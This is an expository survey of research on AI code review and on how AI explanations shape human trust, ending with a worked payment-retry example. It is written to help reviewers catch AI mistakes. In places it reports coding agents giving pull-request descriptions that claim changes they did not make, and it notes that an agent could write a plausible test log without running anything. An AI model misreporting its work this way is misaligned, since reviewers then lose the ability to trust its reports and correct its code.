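Many developers have one model write code and another review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run anything, then submitted either the draft unchanged or a corrected version.

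| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. On these problems, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether a different model had written the code, since GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. Claude working alone got the best result, solving more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost.

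Contest problems are small and self-contained, so the ranking of the two models may not carry over to large codebases. But the experiment shows the danger of letting a reviewer rewrite code without running it. If GPT-5.5 had been allowed only to report faults, with a failing test for each, most of those 13 working programs would probably still have worked after the review.

The argument for a different model is that it should make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers miss a share m₁ and m₂ of the faults. The share that both miss is

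m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each reviewer misses half the faults, the second adds half as much as the first when ρ is 0, because half of what it finds is already known, and nothing when ρ is 1.

Shen and colleagues' data provide a measured value for ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' misses. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort stopped 29 and Haiku at high effort stopped 27. If their misses had been independent, about 13 patches would have slipped past both. Because some patches were hard for every model, 21 did, which makes ρ about 0.57. Adding Haiku raised the share of wrong patches stopped from 53% to 62%, while independent misses would have raised it to 76%.

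Opus and Haiku come from the same company, and errors may overlap less between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer. The correlation is also stronger between more accurate models, which are the ones a team would want as reviewers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give about 33%, because each question had three wrong options.

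Running the same model again can also turn up something new. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, of all the distinct findings from two reviews by the same model, 52.2% appeared in both. If the two reviews made the same number of findings, about 31% of the second review's findings were new. So a team with access to only one good model can reasonably run it again in a fresh conversation. With two equally good models, it makes sense to use the one that didn't write the code, but being different is not a good enough reason to choose a weaker model.

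### People and AI reviewers together

A person and a model may find fewer of the same problems than two models do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared 447 suggestions by human reviewers with the comments that ChatGPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, made on the same 179 pull requests. The model found only 10% of the problems people had raised. It also made 1,189 comments that matched none of theirs, and about 40% of a sample of these were worth considering. If the sample is representative, the model found about 475 useful points that people had missed, roughly as many as people had found. Many were probably minor, and someone would have to separate them from about 700 poor ones.

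Developers vary in how often they act on such comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60% to 70% of such comments stayed unresolved. If most of a tool's comments aren't worth acting on, people will learn to skim them all, even the important ones.

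Showing someone the AI's review first can also make their own review worse. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a ChatGPT review. According to Crupi and colleagues' summary, the developers concentrated on the places the AI had flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. This makes the person more likely to miss what the AI missed, which removes much of the benefit of having both reviews. For a high-stakes change, the person should review the code before reading the AI's findings. An AI's explanation of its own code may have a similar effect on a reader.

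### A reading order for a high-stakes change

The order in which reviewers read files matters because their attention runs out. One study cited by Crupi and colleagues found that a file's position in a review affects whether people find its bugs, yet many review pages list files alphabetically. Assigning reviewers a perspective to read from, such as a tester's or a user's, also helps. Boehm and Basili reported that reviewers with an assigned perspective caught 35% more defects than reviewers without one.

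The reviewer should write down what the code must do before opening it. For the shop's retry code, the list should cover what must happen when the provider accepts a payment, declines it, or accepts it but the reply gets lost. The developer's prompt is useful here. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 people used the prompt they saw, and some checked the code against it line by line. But the prompt will omit anything its author forgot, so the reviewer should make the list before reading it.

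The reviewer reads the tests next, which are usually easier to read than the program because each gives an input and an expected result. The reviewer marks which items on the list have a test and looks for any test that the change deleted or weakened. In the retry example, it should become obvious at this step, perhaps ten minutes into the review, that no test covers a lost reply.

Then the reviewer checks what the new code can reach and what other code depends on it. Has the change added a package, a network connection or access to another database table? Can the retry function now issue refunds as well as charges? Does another part of the shop call it and expect only one attempt? The answers show how far a mistake could spread and sometimes justify pausing the review until the author removes an unnecessary permission.

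The reviewer should read the risky lines only after that, slowly and one at a time. These lines move money, delete data, grant access, handle errors or use something that other threads also use. If a change has 600 lines and 60 of them are risky, reading everything at 300 lines an hour would take two hours. The reviewer could instead spend one hour on the 60 risky lines and one hour skimming the other 540. Skimming at that speed would miss most faults, so this plan makes sense only if tests cover those 540 lines well. The reviewer should read the AI's findings last, because any that fall outside the 60 lines show where the reviewer may have misjudged the risk.

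No experiment seems to have tested this whole sequence. Heander and colleagues designed a similar sequence with practitioners. It goes from an overview to single files and then to short pieces of code, with the risk marked on each file and line. Of 43 developers who watched a demonstration, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, but nobody measured whether it helped them find more faults.

If the risky lines alone would take more than an hour or two to review, the reviewer should return the change and ask for smaller ones. An agent can usually split its work in minutes, much faster than a human programmer could. Khojah and colleagues suggest company rules that limit the size of generated code and require people to review it before it grows complex.

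## Whether explanations change people's trust in AI answers

Developers reviewing an agent's code change usually also see the agent's written explanation of what it did and why the result is right. This explanation may help them find mistakes, or it may only reassure them. Some experiments test this on code and code review, but exam problems and factual questions give cleaner measurements because the researchers know exactly which answers are wrong.

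### Trust, agreement and telling right from wrong

An explanation can change how much people say they trust an AI, how often they accept its answers, and how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Studies often treat these as the same thing. Researchers measure stated trust with questionnaires and agreement by counting how many answers people accept. To measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to count how many of each people accept.

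Suppose people accept a share A of the right answers and a share B of the wrong ones. The difference, A − B, shows how well they discriminate. If half the AI's answers are right, the share of correct judgements is

½A + ½(1 − B) = ½ + ½(A − B)

If half of an AI's answers are correct, and an explanation raises the share of correct answers people accept from 60% to 70% and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 60%, agreement rises by ten points. But people still judge only 55% of the answers correctly, because the explanation hasn't made them any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

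Stated trust can also change without any change in behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, while the other split the text into claims, linked them to evidence in the papers and marked any that had none. Participants trusted the model significantly less after using the second interface, but they changed about as much of its text with both. They found the extra detail useful but cluttered, and they were short of time. The amount of editing is a rough measure, since it doesn't show whether anyone corrected the mistakes, but judging by a trust questionnaire alone, the interface would have seemed to make people more careful.

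### Headlines with true and false explanations

An early study of language models shows how much the way of asking matters. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with an assistant's help. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. Some came with no explanation, some with one before or after the headline, and some with one the researchers had told the model to make up.

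Participants first rated each response by itself, and most agreed with the statement "I trust this assistant." Trust did not differ significantly between types of response (p = 0.60), even when the explanation was false.

When participants ranked responses side by side, they put those with explanations higher and those with false explanations lower. If the model had earlier texts by the same author to draw on, participants preferred explanations that came after the headline. Without those texts, placing the explanation before or after the headline made no detectable difference (p = 0.53).

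The ranking may exaggerate the benefit of explaining. The researchers compared explanations with responses where the model claimed to have thought carefully, rather than with a headline alone, and some participants said such claims made them trust the assistant less. A headline also has no single right answer, so the study couldn't test whether explanations help people spot errors. But people normally see one AI answer at a time, and when participants saw answers this way, they didn't distinguish true explanations from invented ones.

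### Science problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right. The graduates could follow an argument about such a problem but could rarely solve it. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

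The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25, who saw

- only the answer
- the answer and R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates on the way to an answer
- the answer and a short summary of that trace
- the answer and a one-sided justification, written afterwards by another model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it wasn't
- the answer and arguments both for and against it.

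| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

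The share of wrong answers accepted (B) also follows from the paper's figures for overall accuracy and the share of right answers accepted (A), since B = 1 + A − 2 × accuracy. This gives 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47%, in the table's order. These differ slightly from the printed shares because the paper's tables are inconsistent, but the differences don't affect the argument.

People accepted the most wrong answers when they saw a one-sided justification and the fewest when they saw arguments for and against. But on the measure that Palod and colleagues call "false trust" (the last column), the group with no explanation did worst. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they call traces and justifications "persuasive but not informative". In a footnote, they attribute that group's result to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same kind of participants.

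This measure can improve even when people accept more wrong answers. With a one-sided justification, people accepted wrong answers about 4 percentage points more often and right answers about 14 points more often, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

The paper also claims that only arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the group with no explanation. But its table shows that the summary did both too, as did the trace, by a tiny margin. The trace also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones just as well.

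Few of these differences are statistically reliable. Palod and colleagues compared showing arguments for and against an answer with each of the other conditions, but they did not compare those other conditions with showing no explanation. Of 12 comparisons about judging answers, two were significant. People who saw arguments for and against judged more answers correctly than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw a one-sided justification (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for making 12 comparisons. When the raw percentages are compared without the paper's statistical model, the uncertainty ranges for both differences include zero.

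The claim that explanations made people accept more wrong answers than they would have without one is even weaker, because each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The trace raised the share of correct judgements from 53.1% to 60.5%, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it could also be chance.

If the percentages are roughly right, the best kind of explanation depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept them at the rates in the table. With no explanation, they accept 54 wrong answers and reject 356 right ones. With a one-sided justification, they accept 58 wrong answers and reject 234 right ones. With arguments for and against, they accept 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones. Arguments for and against are therefore better than a one-sided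 justification if accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This is almost certainly true of payment code but may not be true of a restaurant suggestion.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped. They found the one-sided justification helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the trace, which came from R1 itself, helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most answers with an unconvincing trace were wrong, so such a trace may have been a useful warning.

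The arguments against an answer were often less specific than they sounded. For one integral, R1's answer was correct, and the case against it listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, without showing that R1 had made any of them. Such a list may help readers decide where to look, but it can also make them doubt a correct answer. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those who saw no explanation judged 80.0% of answers correctly, while those who saw arguments for and against the answer judged 61.5% correctly. These subgroups were small, so the gap is only weak evidence.

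### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment and registered their analysis in advance. Each of 308 adults answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta that was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

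| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference, in points | Rating of the justification for wrong answers, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The differences start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

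Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers, and participants rated the justifications for both at 5.5 out of 7. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases that had one, but this could be enough to explain the benefit of showing sources. When a wrong answer came with sources and no explanation, people opened one 27.9% of the time, and agreement with the answer fell by 10 percentage points. If the whole drop came from people who opened a source, about 36% of them would have had to change their minds, which is plausible. Some people may also have become more careful just from seeing the links.

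Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so these three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Still, the result makes sense, because a reader can find the mistake about Brazil with one division.

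Earlier work on older kinds of AI also found that explanations mainly increased agreement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

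*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports much the same for explanations by language models. People who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, so spending more time on an answer doesn't necessarily mean checking it better.

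### Experiments in which explanations helped

The strongest contrary result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and paid them for each correct answer. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly. Students who saw its answers with its explanations got 72.5% right and were the only group to do better than the AI's 60%. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5%.

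With explanations, students followed the AI 89.2% of the time when it was right, up from 62.5%, and found the correct answer 47.5% of the time when it was wrong, up from 27.5%. The explanations therefore did more than make students obey the AI, although students still answered wrongly in more than half of the cases where it erred. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss as noise.

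The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In a study of 100 students, every form of AI help roughly doubled accuracy compared with working alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy significantly. In a smaller study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

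Explanations can also help when they reveal a weakness. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI responses, one of them deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more. People then saw the same pair with truthful notes about each response, for example that one had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. They chose the better response in 84 of 300 cases without the notes and in 165 with them.

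Only 21 people took part, and six of them completed all the tasks. The notes also nearly revealed which response was worse. Outside an experiment, somebody would have to know about a weakness before disclosing it, and a model can't disclose a mistake it doesn't detect.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, reports that people found an AI's explanations helpful, particularly when its advice was correct or highly confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the evidence mattered most to participants, with or without explanations. They used explanations mainly as signs of where the system might be less reliable. People also looked at the evidence much more when it was placed next to the answer than when it was provided through the usual links.

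### Does the cost of checking explain the split?

These results may be mixed because people check an AI's answer only when it seems worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this by varying the effort and the reward. When the task was hard to do alone, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when the researchers offered a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

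The expected-loss rule for code reviews applies here too, but it weighs the reader's own effort against what the reader gains by catching a mistake. An explanation helps if it makes checking easier without making the check less likely to reveal a mistake. If it is pleasant to read but gives the reader nothing to test, it can only change how they feel about the answer.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had little financial reason to check the AI's answers. The AI was wrong half the time and a correct judgement earned 25 cents, so a perfect check added at most 12.5 cents to expected earnings. The base pay was $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, so the check was worth less than a minute of work. Reading a 250-word justification takes about a minute, and solving the problem would take much longer. A reviewer of payment code has a better reason to check, although the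 company usually bears most of the loss from a missed error.

| Task | What a reader could check cheaply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exam problems, one-sided justification | Very little without knowing the subject | More answers accepted, right and wrong |
| Factual questions, explanation only | Only whether it contradicted itself | More agreement, but less with wrong answers if there was a contradiction |
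| Factual questions, with sources | The answer, by opening a link | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| Visual puzzles | Little, because words had to be matched to shapes | No gain in accuracy |
| Logic questions | Each step, against the text of the question | Large gain in accuracy |

Mistakes in answers to logic questions can be much easier to find when the AI explains its reasoning than when it gives only its conclusion. Suppose a question states that every café that takes cards opens late, and that the Blue Cup opens late. An AI concludes that the Blue Cup takes cards and explains that this follows from the rule about cafés. A reader can compare the explanation with the question and see that the AI has reversed the rule, since a café that takes only cash could open late too.

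In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked facts that an AI had taken from documents. Some had the full document, some had passages that a search tool had picked from it, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages checked about as well as those with the full document, but faster. The explanation also saved time, but people who had it relied too much on the AI and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. Unlike the passages, the explanation didn't let them compare the answer with something the AI hadn't written.

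The table isn't strong proof, because someone who has seen that explanations helped on a task may then judge that the task was easy to check. Cohen and colleagues point out that their two tasks also differed in the model and the quality of its explanations, so they can't say which difference mattered. On the logic questions, accuracy was 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's, even though readers could compare both with the same text, so how clear and complete an explanation is must matter too.

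The reasoning traces were long and difficult to check, but people who saw them told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides. Explanations of wrong answers may look different from explanations of right ones, which would let readers learn from them without checking them. For example, a long, muddled trace may be a sign that the model struggled, much as clumsy code can be a sign that a programmer did.

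A justification requested after the answer lacks this signal. Palod and colleagues told a model to defend every answer, and Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. Both methods produce unusually smooth defences of wrong answers, so these experiments may exaggerate how misleading an ordinary explanation is. They are a good guide to what happens when a team asks a model to justify work it has already finished.

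The effort of checking is therefore probably a large part of the answer, since the 2022 experiments varied it directly and overreliance changed as predicted. It doesn't explain everything, and nobody seems to have varied effort, clarity and the model's accuracy in one experiment. Accuracy may matter a great deal. Theta and the AIs in the exam and logic experiments were wrong in 40% to 50% of cases, so a participant who checked carefully would soon find mistakes. People who use a model that is wrong one time in 50 would find very few, and they may stop checking.

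### How often AI answers come with something to check

In everyday use, AI answers refer to evidence far more often than they provide it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from real conversations up to October 2025. Among answers that contained something checkable, 31.9% used phrases such as "research shows" or otherwise appealed to an outside authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The true share with links was probably higher, because saved conversations don't always preserve them. Assistants may also have changed since then.

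Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to these answers. In the rest, they carried on without a visible check, though some may have looked the answer up elsewhere. The records don't include such lookups or whether the answers were right, so they can't be used to measure how often carrying on was a mistake. The study also counts asking the assistant "Are you sure?" as a check, although this only produces more text from the same model.

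## What a reviewer should ask the AI to show

A reviewer can ask an agent for something to run or measure instead of asking whether it is sure of its code. Studies suggest that the form of an explanation affects how programmers respond to it, though few measured whether it helped them catch mistakes.

### Explaining an AI's advice on a pull request

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real pull requests with advice from GPT-4o, now an old model. About half the participants worked as developers. The requests came from a public collection of Python algorithms, and each changed fewer than 55 lines. Participants saw three requests with only the AI's recommendation, three with its review comments as well, and three with the comments plus detailed explanations, which appeared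 when participants pointed at highlighted code.

| Shown with the recommendation | Trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.41 | 66.67% | 164 seconds |
| Review comments | 3.77 | 89.22% | 148 seconds |
| Comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% | 166 seconds |

People trusted the AI most when they had full explanations, but agreed with it most when they had only the comments. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither difference between these two conditions was significant. Compared with a recommendation alone, full explanations led to significantly more trust, and comments alone led to significantly more agreement. Review time did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

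Gao and colleagues suggest that full explanations gave people more to object to. Every written response that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning came from someone shown a full explanation, including one participant who noticed that the argument contradicted the final recommendation. But many people probably didn't read the explanations in full. The comments averaged 320 words and the explanations another 473, so reading both at 250 words a minute would take more than three minutes. The average participant spent 2 minutes 46 seconds on the whole task, including the code.

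The study did not test whether explanations help people catch wrong advice, because the AI's recommendation always matched what the project had decided. The comments could have produced the same 89% by making people more willing to accept any advice, even wrong advice. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up with deliberately flawed recommendations. A programming error also paired some requests with some conditions too often, so the requests themselves may explain part of the differences between conditions.

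### Highlights and warnings in AI-written code

Some tools mark the parts of a suggestion that are most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short pieces of faulty code from an early OpenAI model and ten minutes to fix each. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens the model had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had usually changed when repairing the same code.

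Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help. A model may assign a low probability to a variable name just because many other names would do, and a high probability to a common mistake. Highlighting the tokens most likely to be edited cut the average time to 8.6 minutes, compared with 9.6 minutes with low-probability highlights and 9.3 with none. People also passed more tests when they saw the likely edits (50%, compared with 30% and 38%), but the differences in accuracy weren't significant.

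The useful highlights were based on fixes that six programmers had already made to each piece of code, which a real tool couldn't count on having. The highlights may also have stopped people from looking elsewhere in the code. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed in an edge case. Three of the nine people with that highlight submitted this version, as did two of the 11 without highlights. People with the highlight took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without. There were too few people to prove anything, but the result is a reason not to treat unmarked code as checked.

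Explicit warnings don't always work either. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to store passwords safely. Most had an AI assistant that the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, an old function so fast that attackers can try billions of guesses a second. Of those warned that the AI's suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted weak code, often confident that it was secure. A short program that recovers a password from its stored MD5 value might have convinced more of them, because they could have run it themselves.

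Asking for security at the start seems to help. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that explicit security instructions steered developers who used AI towards secure code. Without such instructions, people often leave security out. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched professional engineers work with a coding agent. None mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risks in an interview.

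Developers also misjudge whether their code is secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professionals wrote programs with or without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would assess security. None wrote a fully secure program, and many didn't realise that theirs wasn't. A developer's claim that AI-written code is secure therefore needs evidence as much as the agent's does.

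### Descriptions that don't match the code

The explanation reviewers see most often is the description at the top of a pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score depends partly on whether a description that mentions tests comes with a change to a test file. By this score, 406 of the pull requests (1.7%) were badly mismatched.

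The true share is probably a little higher. In a sample that people checked by hand, the score flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of its flags were right. If those rates held for all the descriptions, about 2.4% would be badly wrong, but this is a rough estimate because the sample wasn't random. Gong and colleagues also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description included changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

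A wrong description does much less to prevent a pull request from being merged than the overall acceptance rates suggest. Projects accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. But 234 of the 406 badly mismatched requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Many may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the rest.

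Most descriptions fit their code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' messages for single commits matched the code slightly better than people's did, but their summaries of whole pull requests matched slightly worse. Similarity is a loose standard, though, because "retries declined cards" and "never retries declined cards" are about the same subject and could both score well against the same code.

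### Persuasive and checkable justifications

A justification is checkable if it gives the reviewer something to do that would turn out differently if the claim were false. A specific input with its expected result is checkable because the reviewer can run the code on it, but a statement like "I handled all edge cases" gives the reviewer nothing to run.

| Evidence | How the reviewer checks it | What it leaves open |
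|---|---|---|
| A test that failed before the change and passes now | Run it on both versions and read the failure message | Every case the test doesn't cover |
| A reproduction of a fault | Run the given input and compare the result | Similar inputs that may still fail |
| A benchmark log | Repeat one measurement with the same hardware and baseline | Other inputs and machines |
| A proof | Run the proof checker and read the statement it proves | Everything in the trust boundary |
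| A list of untested cases | Try the most worrying one | Cases that nobody thought of |

The failure message matters because a test can fail on the old code for a reason unrelated to the fault. For example, a test that calls a function added by the change will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there.

An agent can also write a plausible log without running anything. Baltes and colleagues describe a similar problem from philosophy, in which someone trusts a system because of its good performance reports, but the trust is misplaced because the reports are forged. The team's own test system should therefore produce the logs, or the reviewer should repeat part of the work. AI reviewers that run code can also supply reproductions, as the Claude models did for most of the Django patches they rejected.

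*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 59.5% of respondents wanted something such as a human rationale, disclosure of AI use, a description consistent with the code, or a clear owner before they would review an AI-written pull request. These requirements help a reviewer decide whether to start and whom to ask. A stated purpose also saves time. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain of having to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code. Some respondents also run the changes themselves and inspect the tests, which can show that the code works in a way that a rationale and an owner don't.

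### One payment change, defended twice

Suppose the online shop's agent has rewritten the retry code so that every attempt carries a reference number, which lets the payment provider recognise a repeat. The agent first defends the change like this:

> This change makes checkout more resilient. If the provider doesn't answer, the function retries up to three times, and a unique reference number protects customers from duplicate charges. The code follows industry best practice, all tests pass, and the change is safe to merge.

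In ten minutes, a reviewer can confirm that the code retries at most three times, sends a reference number and passes the tests. The claim about duplicate charges matters most, but the paragraph has no example of a situation where the protection works. To check the claim, she would have to think of one, build a stand-in for the provider and write a test, which would probably take longer than ten minutes.

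She asks the agent to try again with evidence, and gets this:

- **Lost reply:** a test in which the provider takes the payment but its reply never arrives. The old code charges the customer twice and the new code once. Commands for running both are included.
- **Declined card:** a test showing that the function submits a declined card only once.
- **Not tested:** two calls for the same order, and thousands of checkouts retrying at the same moment.
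- **Strongest case against merging:** the function creates a new reference number every time it runs. If all four attempts go unanswered and the customer presses "Pay" again, the second call uses a different number, so the provider may charge twice.

The reviewer takes about three minutes to run the lost-reply test on both versions, two to read the stand-in and make sure it records the charge before dropping the reply, and one to check the declined card. In the remaining four minutes, she finds the line that creates the reference number, changes the test to call the function twice, and sees two charges.

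| What the reviewer wants to know | With the paragraph | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change fix the lost-reply fault? | Unknown | Yes, within one call |
| Does a declined card go through only once? | Perhaps, from reading the code | Yes, in the tested case |
| Can a customer still pay twice? | Unknown | Yes, by pressing "Pay" again |
| What if thousands of checkouts retry together? | Unknown, and easy to overlook | Unknown, but on the list |

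She rejects the change and asks the agent to create one reference number for each order and save it with the order. The agent's first paragraph was accurate about the retry limit and the tests, but its claim that the reference number protects customers from duplicate charges was true only for retries within a single call.

The case against merging was useful because it included a sequence of events she could try. A vague objection, such as "retries may cause duplicate charges", would have taken up her time and might have made her doubt sound code. Some of the arguments against answers in the exam-problem experiment were vague in this way, so each objection should come with an input and the bad result it would cause.

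Another agent, or the same model in a fresh conversation, should write the case against deploying the code. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which seeing several, possibly inconsistent, answers from a model reduced people's overreliance on it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

An AI's verdict can draw reviewers' attention away from problems it doesn't mention, as happened to developers who started from a ChatGPT review. One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls such measures cognitive forcing functions. A review page could ask reviewers to give their own answer before it reveals the agent's, name the most likely failure before it shows the test results, or give a reason tied to evidence before they accept a high-risk change.

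Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested measures of this kind in 2021 with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. The measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Choosing an ingredient is much quicker than reviewing code, so both the benefit and the annoyance could differ for code reviewers.

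If a reviewer handles 20 changes a day and spends five minutes writing a first verdict on each, the verdicts take 100 minutes. Writing them only for the two riskiest changes takes ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

Experienced reviewers may also learn to type anything that gets them past the form. In the pilot for Gao and colleagues' study, some people finished suspiciously fast, so the researchers required a written reason for every decision. In the main study, the fastest participant still finished in 4 minutes 10 seconds, less than half a minute per pull request, and 30 of the 306 written responses gave no specific reason.

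The reviewer needs to see the purpose of the change and its tests from the start, so the page should hide only the agent's verdict and arguments. For the payment change, the reviewer would need to write only one sentence, such as "I would reject this if a customer could pay twice after a lost reply." To test whether the step is worth keeping, a team can plant known faults in some changes and compare how many faults reviewers catch with and without it.

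### How much evidence to ask for

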